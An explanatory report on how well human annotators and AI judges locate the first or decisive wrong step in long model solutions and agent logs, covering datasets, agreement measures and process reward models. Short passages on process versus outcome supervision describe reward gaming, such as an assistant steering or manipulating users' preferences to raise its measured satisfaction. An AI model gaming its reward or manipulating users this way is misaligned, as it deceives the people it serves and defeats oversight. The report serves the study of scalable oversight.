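# Can human overseers locate the step where a long AI output went wrong?

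## What it means to locate an error, and how agreement is measured

Error localization is the task of identifying where a piece of reasoning or a series of actions went wrong. It has become its own research subject because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now produce long outputs. A model that solves a mathematics problem writes a chain of paragraphs before it gives an answer. A model that works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task, leaves a log of messages and actions that can run to hundreds of entries. In this report, a step is one numbered paragraph of a solution or one numbered message or action in a log, and a trajectory is the complete log of an agent's run.

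When a long AI output fails, or when someone wants to know whether to rely on it, a person or another model has to read it and find the fault. In most studies of how well they do this, annotators read the outputs and write down the number of the step they think is wrong. The researchers settle on one reference label for each output, then count how often a model or another person names the same step. This work is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for people to check in full.

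### Why an overseer needs the place

An overseer who knows only that an output is wrong can discard it or ask for another. One who knows which step went wrong can keep the steps before it and redo only the rest. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested how much this helps. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, solve short puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and then redo its work from a chosen step. When it restarted from the step with the first mistake, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with only 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step.

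Locating errors also matters for training. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward for each attempt shifts its future behavior. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a failed attempt lowers the probability of every step in it, including the good ones, and a successful attempt reinforces any bad steps in it. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes it as the shared bottleneck in training models to reason and to act, and as more severe for agents, whose trajectories run from ten to more than a hundred turns.

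Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *InT* that locating an error helped a small model little on hard problems unless the model also had a good correction. They took 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model carried on from its first wrong step, its success rate was 0.0713%. When the researchers cut the solution just before that step and let the model try again, the rate was 0.0726%, which is no real gain. The rate rose to 1.56% when they replaced the wrong step with a correction that the same model had written after comparing its attempt with a reference solution. Corrections that the model wrote without the reference solution brought the rate to only 0.171%. So a second try from the right place was often enough on Tyen's easy puzzles, but on hard problems the model also needed to know what was wrong. According to labels from another model,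 Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

A solution can reach the correct answer through a wrong step, for example when two mistakes cancel out or when the model guesses a pattern that happens to hold. In *ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, annotators with doctoral-level training found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions that correctly answered grade-school problems and in 51.8% of the solutions that correctly answered the hardest olympiad problems. Checking only the final answer would have missed all of these errors. Such errors matter even more in a proof, because the reader wants the reasoning itself.

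### One wrong step in a cosine problem

A problem in the same dataset asks for the whole number n, between 0 and 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, solved it as follows, with the steps numbered from 0 as in the dataset:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°).
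- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

From there the solution arrives at n = 28. Steps 0 and 1 are right. Step 2 is wrong, but the error is easy to miss because the step begins with a true statement, that cosine is symmetric about 180°. The formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°, the correct answer. The solution's formula lacks a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The reference label is therefore 2.

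Step 3 is harder to grade than step 2. Its claim that cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true and follows from the line above. An annotator who checks only the algebra will mark it correct, while one who asks whether the solution is still heading toward the answer will mark it wrong, and neither is being careless. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the earliest error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, likewise gave feedback only up to the first incorrect step, and Tyen and colleagues had their annotators skip whatever came after it. This convention gives each solution a single label that people can compare, but it leaves any later, unrelated error unrecorded, and a reader who finds only that error scores zero.

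### Detection and localization, first error and decisive error

Anyone with a calculator can see that 28 is wrong, because cos 568° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88. This judgment that an output contains an error somewhere is called detection. Localization means identifying which of the four steps failed, in this case step 2. A reader who blames step 1 has detected the error but not located it, and a study that scores only detection would count this reader as correct.

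With an answer key, detecting a wrong answer takes almost no effort, and all the work is in locating the error. Without one, the two tasks are more alike because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, deciding whether a solution is correct then amounts to looking for its first mistake. Some answers can be checked with a shortcut, such as using a calculator, but a long proof or a market analysis rarely can.

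The first error is the earliest wrong step, whether or not it did any harm. In the cosine solution, it also ruined the answer. In an agent's log, the first error and the decisive error, which causes the failure, can be different steps because agents notice and undo some of their mistakes. Suppose a coding agent opens the wrong file at step 4, notices at step 6 and goes back, then types a wrong constant into the right file at step 20, and the tests fail at step 35. The first error is step 4 and the decisive error is step 20. Step 35 only exposes the decisive error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the decisive error the root cause and defines it as the earliest recorded step that introduces an error relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end. This definition excludes steps that only carry out, pass on or expose an existing error. Other datasets of agent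 logs use different definitions, for instance the step where failure becomes inevitable.

Finding the decisive error requires more work from an annotator than finding the first error. An annotator looking for the first error in the cosine solution can stop at step 2. To find the decisive error in a log, the annotator has to read to the end to see whether the agent repaired the mistake, and has to judge what caused the failure as well as what was incorrect. Two annotators can disagree about the cause even if they agree on every fact in the log.

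### Process reward models, critique models and proof assistants

A process reward model scores each step of an output. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on steps that people had labeled positive, negative or neutral. Training on feedback about each step is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only the final result. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the score for the whole solution. If four steps get 0.95 each and a fifth gets 0.10, the solution scores about 0.08. To locate an error, researchers set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two main uses for these models: choosing among several candidate solutions and supplying rewards in reinforcement learning.

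Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that human labelling of steps is hard to scale. The usual automatic substitute has a model continue from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This count can misjudge whether the step is correct. For example, a wrong step scores well if it happens to lead to right answers. Their method has a model write a verdict on each step and then on the whole output, but rewards it only when the overall verdict is right. They reason that better checking of steps should lead to better overall verdicts.

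A critique model reads an output and explains in words what is wrong and where. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that Zheng and colleagues tested on the cosine solution, flagged the identity in step 2 as doubtful and tried it on 30°. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the identity fails, and the model reported step 2 as the error. A person can confirm that argument in a few seconds, whereas a bare score of 0.10 gives them no argument to check. The reader still has to check the critique, because it can be fluent but wrong.

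A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents as a remedy for a trust bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result that new work relies on. If a line does not follow from what precedes it, Lean reports the failure at that line, so the software locates errors in formal proofs. It can check even very long proofs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later.

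The certificate rests on four criteria: the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and independent checking programs accept the proof. Software can check nearly all of this, but experts in number theory still had to vet the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, explains that AI-written code needs such tests before anyone can rely on it. The post also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without any had to be retracted over a sign error, the same sort of mistake as in the cosine solution. Agents' logs and most everyday reasoning have no formal version, so a reader has to find the error.

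### How studies score a judge

Exact-step accuracy is the share of flawed outputs for which the judge, human or machine, names the reference step. Accuracy within k steps also counts answers up to k steps away from it. If the reference is step 73 and the judge answers 76, the answer is wrong under the exact measure but correct within 5 steps, the allowance that Zhang and colleagues use. That allowance is more lenient for shorter outputs. Any answer would count as correct in a six-step solution, but at most 11 possible answers, or 7%, would in a log of 156 steps, the average in their dataset.

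Neither measure looks at sound outputs, so neither penalizes a judge for finding fault with everything. Studies that include sound outputs therefore work with two numbers. Call *a* the judge's accuracy on flawed outputs and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, where the right response is that there is no error. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average, (a + b)/2. The F1 score in *ProcessBench* is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which falls toward zero when either number does. (Elsewhere F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.) Three invented judges show how the measures diverge:

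| Judge | Accuracy on flawed outputs (a) | Accuracy on sound outputs (b) | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic-mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Even-handed | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A judge who never finds an error still gets a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable measure for detection, where a coin flip also scores 0.50. The harmonic mean is more informative for localization, because naming the right step out of many is the harder part of the task, and under the harmonic mean a high *b* cannot make up for failing at it.

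All of these scores compare the judge with a reference label, so the label's own quality matters. The usual evidence for it is inter-rater agreement, how often annotators who work independently give the same label. Raw agreement can mislead, because some of it comes from chance. If two annotators each call 90% of outputs flawed, entirely at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts this part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

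κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of cases in which one annotator uses it by the share in which the other does, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. If two annotators name the same step in 40% of solutions and would do so by chance in 15%, then κ = (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.25 / 0.85, or about 0.29. This is well below 0.6, which is generally acceptable according to the guide.

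The correction for chance shrinks as outputs get longer. If annotators spread their choices evenly over 100 steps, chance agreement is 0.01, and the same 40% gives a kappa of 0.39. This form of kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so naming step 74 instead of 73 counts as much as naming step 5 instead of 73.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

If each flawed output has one true error step, the rate at which two annotators agree limits their average accuracy. Suppose they name the same step in a share A of cases. Both can be right in those cases, but at most one can be right in the rest, so their two accuracies add up to at most 2A + (1 − A) = 1 + A, and their average accuracy is at most (1 + A)/2. If A is 0.40, the limit is 0.70. This holds however the annotators make mistakes, but the limit is loose, because they reach it only if both are right every time they agree and one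 is right every time they disagree.

A tighter limit follows if the annotators are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Let each be right with probability p. Both are then right in a share p² of cases, and they agree whenever both are right, so A is at least p² and p is at most √A. For A = 0.40, the limit is 0.63. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove the underlying inequality, that agreement is at least the product of the two accuracies, from the weaker assumption that one annotator being right does not make the other less likely to be right. That assumption seems plausible for step labels, since some errors are easier to see than others.

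The value 0.40 is realistic, since pairs of annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues named the same step of an agent's log 40.3% of the time. If one such annotator's labels served as the reference, and 63% of them were right, a flawless judge would score only 63% against them. Careful studies therefore adjudicate disagreements, either through discussion or by asking another expert. If some logs have two defensible answers, the assumption of one true step fails, and the limits based on it no longer hold. Low agreement then reflects an unclear question as much as weak annotators.

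Low agreement limits how accurate a group of annotators can be, but high agreement does not guarantee that they are accurate. Two annotators who always blame the step where the tests failed, instead of the step that introduced the fault, will agree perfectly and be wrong every time. Xu and colleagues make the same point about identical labels in general, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds that agreement figures are still useful for exposing unclear guidelines and inconsistent use of categories. People given the same instructions or the same reference solution can easily make the same mistake. High agreement is most convincing when the errors leave little room for opinion. Tyen and colleagues chose their puzzles partly for that quality, and report values between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two annotators.

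Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding disputed cases. If two annotators agree on 60 of 100 solutions and the team discards 30 of the 40 disputed ones, agreement rises to 86%, although the annotators are no better at finding errors. Discarding can be sensible, since a label that experts cannot settle makes a poor reference, but it changes what the dataset measures. Zheng and colleagues lost about 30% of their solutions in annotation, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed, and they acknowledge that the missing solutions may include those to particularly challenging problems.

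## Short solutions labelled step by step, 2022 to 2023

Researchers collected the first large sets of step labels to train models, and they measured how well people find errors mostly while checking the quality of their data. Three studies from 2022 and 2023, which used short solutions to school mathematics problems and simple puzzles, set the pattern for later work. The models they tested are long out of date, but their findings about human labels still apply.

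### The original case for supervising steps

The early argument for feedback on steps was partly about safety. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organization that works on AI reasoning, describes systems ranging from outcome-based to process-based. One example is a system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. If the system is outcome-based, it learns from business returns, so its training favors whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to propose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools. Ought preferred process-based systems because they can work where nobody has outcomes to train on, as in long-range forecasting, and because they have less opportunity to game the measure of success.

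Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, explain how rewarding outcomes can encourage gaming. An assistant trained to maximize the satisfaction its users report might learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for a later shift in users' preferences, so training does not encourage it to cause one. However, people have to understand the steps to judge them. Measuring the power consumption of a finished chip layout is simple, for example, but judging the decisions that led to it takes an expert. The researchers also caution that the steps a model writes down may not match the computation that produced its answer.

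Process supervision depends on people being able to tell good steps from bad ones. If they miss bad steps, it will reward steps that only look right.

### Grade-school problems and the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model could no longer "reach the correct solution without undoing that step". Under the second condition, even a true statement could count as a mistake. The researchers then labeled the steps before the marked one correct and the rest incorrect.

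At first they also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the bad step. They dropped this because the task was hard to explain precisely and they had no easy way to compute agreement on the corrections. Some corrections also stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had taken a different but valid route.

Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified as annotators by finding the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. The researchers had two people label 20% of the training problems, and removed the work of four annotators whose agreement with others was below 75%. They also removed problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. Together, these steps removed about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated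 because the researchers measured agreement on the same problems they had used to decide whom to remove.

Agreement was much lower on solutions with correct final answers. To measure the trace error rate, the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step, the researchers had two raters check every step of 200 such solutions from each of ten models. The raters agreed on whether a solution was sound in 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.34. Because most of the solutions were sound, chance agreement was high, at about 80% as implied by the kappa formula.

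The results table therefore gives a range with each trace error rate. The low figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error in it, and the high figure counts it if either did. One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, averaged 19.8%, with a range from 7.9% to 31.7%. The raters disagreed on 23.8% of its solutions, and when at least one of them found an error, both did only a quarter of the time. The model with the lowest rate averaged 3.4%, with a range from 0.0% to 6.8%, so the raters never both found an error in the same solution.

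The mathematics was easy and the raters were screened, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The published examples suggest that raters differed over how much sloppiness to forgive. One problem concerns a boat that takes on two liters of water for every ten feet it travels. The model wrote 0.2 liters for every ten feet instead of every foot, then calculated 0.2 times 80 as 1.6, but still gave the correct final answer, 16. Another solution contains the nonsensical sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", although the arithmetic around it is right. In a third case, a rater marked a blank line as an error, but the researchers considered the solution correct. Uesato and colleagues explain the gap in agreement similarly, saying that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistake, while an error in a solution with a right answer can be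 more subtle.

### PRM800K: 800,000 labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 80 times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4 to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one way of solving the problem.

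The labeling instructions define three labels. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution. Every other step is negative. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral more loosely, as the label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is valid but a poor suggestion. The third label let the researchers put off deciding whether to count such steps as good or bad, and the decision made little difference. Their best model solved 78.2% of the test problems when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they counted them as bad.

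The researchers looked for convincing wrong answers to label, meaning solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in the wrong result. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them would improve it more than labelling obvious blunders. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In a later simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful for training as labels on solutions chosen at random.

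Labelers stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. In an earlier phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labelers had compared several possible next steps and could write their own. They spent much of that phase on long, repetitive solutions that made slow progress.

Before the main phase, each labeler answered 30 screening questions for which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Only labelers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers also slipped 10 to 20 test problems into each round, removed labelers whose work got worse, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. The screening questions and test problems compare labelers with the researchers, so they don't show how often two labelers would independently name the same step.

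Selecting wrong answers also made the labelers' task clearer. Only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in the right answer, so PRM800K contains relatively little of the material on which Uesato and colleagues' raters disagreed. It is better evidence of how well people find an error that is certainly there than of how well they judge whether there is one.

### Process supervision against outcome supervision

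In the grade-school study, the two kinds of supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct final answers, the average trace error rate was 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The ranges overlap (the second model's is 4.8% to 18.0%), but the second model has the lower rate whether a flaw counts only when both raters mark it or when either one does.

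Lightman and colleagues compared reward models instead. They generated many solutions to each problem, had a reward model choose one, and counted how often the chosen solution's answer was right. The process reward model reached its 78.2% on 500 held-out problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

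That comparison is imperfect because the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with the large process reward model labeling solutions instead of humans. They trained small models on identical solutions, labeled either step by step or only as a whole. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage of step labels in terms of credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information. Step labels show how many of the first steps were right and where the first error occurred. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near tie in the earlier study to its small scale, since in their own data a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

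These results show that step labels help a model choose good solutions, but they do not measure how often the model finds the step with the error. The paper includes cases where the reward model missed an error. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways to exchange the same color, one for each color, out of 30 possible exchanges, giving a probability of 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the color Alice moved, and he can return either one, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

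The evidence for the safety argument is also indirect. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, OpenAI says the method has an alignment benefit because it trains models to reason in ways people endorse. But in the experiments, the researchers trained only the reward models on step-level feedback and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a method with a safety rationale could improve performance, although such methods sometimes reduce it, but said that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues had already given a reason for doubt: in mathematics a bad step usually makes the answer wrong, while in other fields bad behavior, such as manipulating users, can improve the measured outcome.

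### BIG-Bench Mistake: errors that leave little room for opinion

Tyen and colleagues wanted errors outside mathematics that anyone could recognize. They took five tasks from the test collection BIG-Bench: sorting words alphabetically, following objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. For each of the first four, they took 300 solutions by PaLM 2, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. At least three annotators without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each of these solutions, and the majority label became the reference. A program labeled most of the bracket solutions by comparing their steps with correct ones.

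One solution in the dataset sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step lists three of them in the right order but leaves out "hypochlorite". The fifth step lists all four correctly. The final answer is correct, but the reference label places the mistake at step 4 because that list is incomplete.

Flawed solutions with right answers were common in the task of ordering things from clues. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300 solutions, so at least 39 of the 45 with right answers were flawed. Yet agreement on this task was almost perfect, with an alpha of 0.996. Raters can evidently agree about such solutions when the rules for a correct step are exact. In a word problem, they also have to judge whether a loosely worded sentence is good enough. However, the tasks with exact rules are artificial, as Tyen and colleagues acknowledge.

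Models of the time did badly on these puzzles. GPT-4 did best, either naming the mistaken step or correctly reporting no mistake for 52.87% of the solutions. The researchers asked models to locate the mistake in the whole solution, to answer yes or no for each step, or to reason in writing about each step before judging it. With more questions, models found more of the mistakes but also reported more that weren't there. On the bracket task, GPT-4 located 7% of the mistakes when it judged whole solutions and 44% when it reasoned about every step, but its accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell from 98% to 14%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whole solutions to the sorting task, it was right about every solution without a mistake but located none of the mistakes in the rest.

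Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, also found that searching for mistakes was a poor way to predict whether an answer was wrong. In a set where 85% of answers were wrong, it was not much better than calling every answer wrong.

The same models could often fix a mistake once they had its location. PaLM 2 corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers without being given an explanation of what was wrong. The researchers cut its solution just before the first mistake, had it write up to eight new versions of that step with more randomness, kept one that differed from the original, and let it continue. Depending on the task, this also made between 0% and 11% of the right answers wrong when the restart was at the true location, and between 7% and 16% when it was at a random one. The method could therefore make a model that is already nearly always right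 less accurate.

Without a human label, another method must locate the error. Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying accuracy and found that on most tasks the gains outweighed the losses once the locator was about 60% to 70% accurate. GPT-4's overall accuracy was below that range. The researchers also trained a small model on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It beat a much larger model on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from only 6% to 38%.

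### Newer models on the same puzzles

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have since closed much of the gap. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, using rewards for answers that a program can check and sometimes process reward models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested several on BIG-Bench Mistake. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was the strongest overall. The table compares its accuracy with two sets of GPT-4 scores from Tyen and colleagues, one using whole solutions and the other using whichever of their three methods worked best on each task.

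| Task | Average steps | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Order from clues | 8.3 | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the whole-solution scores, which overstates the progress on some tasks. On shuffled objects, GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% when it could reason about each step. On arithmetic and brackets, the improvement is large by either comparison, and o3 achieved it without the three worked examples in GPT-4's prompt. On word sorting, o3 still gets about a third wrong. Disputed labels probably explain little of that, because the annotators agreed closely on the task (alpha 0.979).

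Training models to reason at length seems to account for part of the change. Of two same-sized versions of Qwen3, an open model, the one that writes a long chain of thought located 50.8% of the first mistakes in word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the other. The two were almost equal on arithmetic and shuffled objects. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when they reused the bracket task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 8%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 56% and 55%.

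The improvement did not extend to all short material. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in the solution to a visual puzzle. GPT-5 found that step 52.6% of the time, and the best model in the comparison found it 62.3% of the time. These scores are for direct answers, and letting the models reason first changed them only marginally.

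## ProcessBench: doctoral annotators and automatic checkers on competition mathematics

PRM800K is large but a poor test of whether a model can locate an error. In the part of its test set from the main labeling phase, solutions stop at the first wrong step, so a model could find the error by always naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team counted only 90 complete solutions in the rest of the test set. They built ProcessBench in 2024 to provide a larger test with harder problems.

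### 3,400 solutions cut into comparable steps

ProcessBench has 400 cases from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain competition and olympiad problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Half of the solutions in each collection have a correct final answer.

Some models start a new paragraph after almost every equation in their solutions, while others pack several deductions into one. The team therefore removed all line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team removed any whose final answer no longer matched the original.

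The solutions are short. Flawed ones average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.9 in OlympiadBench. Many of the errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 for the two easier collections and steps 1 to 5 for the two harder ones. Annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. This rule matters for some of the 2026 scores.

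### Why the annotators needed reference solutions

ProcessBench's annotators all had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They only had to check solutions, but when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, they hesitated, worked more slowly and produced worse labels. The team then gave them the reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check every step. OpenAI's labelers had worked without reference solutions, and an overseer of new AI work would usually have to do the same.

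Three annotators labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three had given the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded solutions that annotators had approved although the final answer was wrong. These made up less than 1% and were mostly on olympiad problems. Unless the reference answers were wrong, these cases show that several experts can miss the same error. In all, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

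The table gives the share of retained solutions on which the first three annotators agreed.

| Collection | Flawed solutions | First three agreed | Sound solutions | First three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 66.7% | 193 | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 59.4% | 406 | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 52.8% | 339 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 47.8% | 241 | 80.1% |

Annotators agree more often on sound solutions partly because they only have to agree that nothing is wrong, while on a flawed solution they can agree that it fails and still name different steps. Agreement on both kinds of solution also falls as the problems get harder.

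These figures overstate agreement because they leave out the discarded solutions. For almost all of those, no three of the five annotators agreed, so the first three cannot have agreed. The first three agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 retained cases, but the rate drops to about 46% when the discarded solutions are included. If the overall 30% discard rate also applied to flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators agreed on about 33% of them instead of 47.8%. The true rate is probably even lower, since harder problems produced more disputes.

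Agreement among three people is also a stricter measure than the pairwise agreement that most studies report. When a fourth annotator settled a case, two of the first three had already agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. With these pairs counted, pairwise agreement was between 56% and 65% on the retained flawed solutions from Omni-MATH. This is higher than the 40.3% for agents' logs, but the ProcessBench annotators had reference solutions and shorter texts, and the count excludes unresolved disputes.

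### Right answers with wrong steps

Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found an error in 7 of 200 from GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 from MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 from OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 from Omni-MATH (51.8%). The error rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as much worse than the others. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers would have rewarded all 521 flawed solutions.

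The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, but newer training data has the same problem. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to find the first error in a summary of a long solution. They ran it eight times on each of 674,000 mathematics entries in a widely used collection of solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The collection's makers had filtered it only by final answer. The checker reported an error in at least six of the eight runs for 53,700 entries. Human experts examined 50 of these and found a real fault in 44, which implies that at least 7% of the whole collection is flawed. In 19 of the 50, the solution had changed the problem or added a condition to it.

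### How a model names a step

With a process reward model, the location it gives for an error depends on the threshold researchers choose. Suppose a model scores the four steps of the cosine solution 0.97, 0.94, 0.31 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step below the threshold is step 2, which is the correct location. With a threshold of 0.3, no step falls below it and the result is "no error". For these models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four collections. A separate threshold for each collection would have raised the average of one such model, Skywork-PRM-7B, only from 42.1 to about 43.9, so the threshold was not its main weakness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes another method, which uses the change in score from the end of one step to the end of the next.

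A critique model needs no threshold. It receives the problem and the numbered paragraphs, with instructions to review them in order and return the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues ran each open critique model eight times and took the most common answer. Voting raised QwQ-32B-Preview's average F1 to 71.5, from about 49 when it gave a single answer with the randomness turned off. The process reward models had no such vote, so the comparison somewhat favors the critique models.

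### Labels from sampled continuations

Most open process reward models of the time had learned from automatic labels based on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a quantity by repeated random sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, applied it as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it.
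2. Cut the solution off after the step to be labeled.
3. Have a language model, the completer, write N different continuations from there to a final answer. Math-Shepherd used N = 8.
4. Count how many continuations reach the known answer; call the count c.
5. Convert the count into a label. The soft label is c/N. The hard label is 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.
6. Repeat for each of the other steps.

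In this way they labeled about 440,000 solutions without anyone reading the steps. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and acknowledged that this definition adds some noise.

After the false identity in the cosine solution, for example, one continuation might return to 208°, subtract it from 360° and arrive at the correct answer, 152, so the hard label for the false step would be 1. A correct step can also get a 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. The method measures whether the completer can still reach the correct answer from a given step, which depends on the completer as well as on the step.

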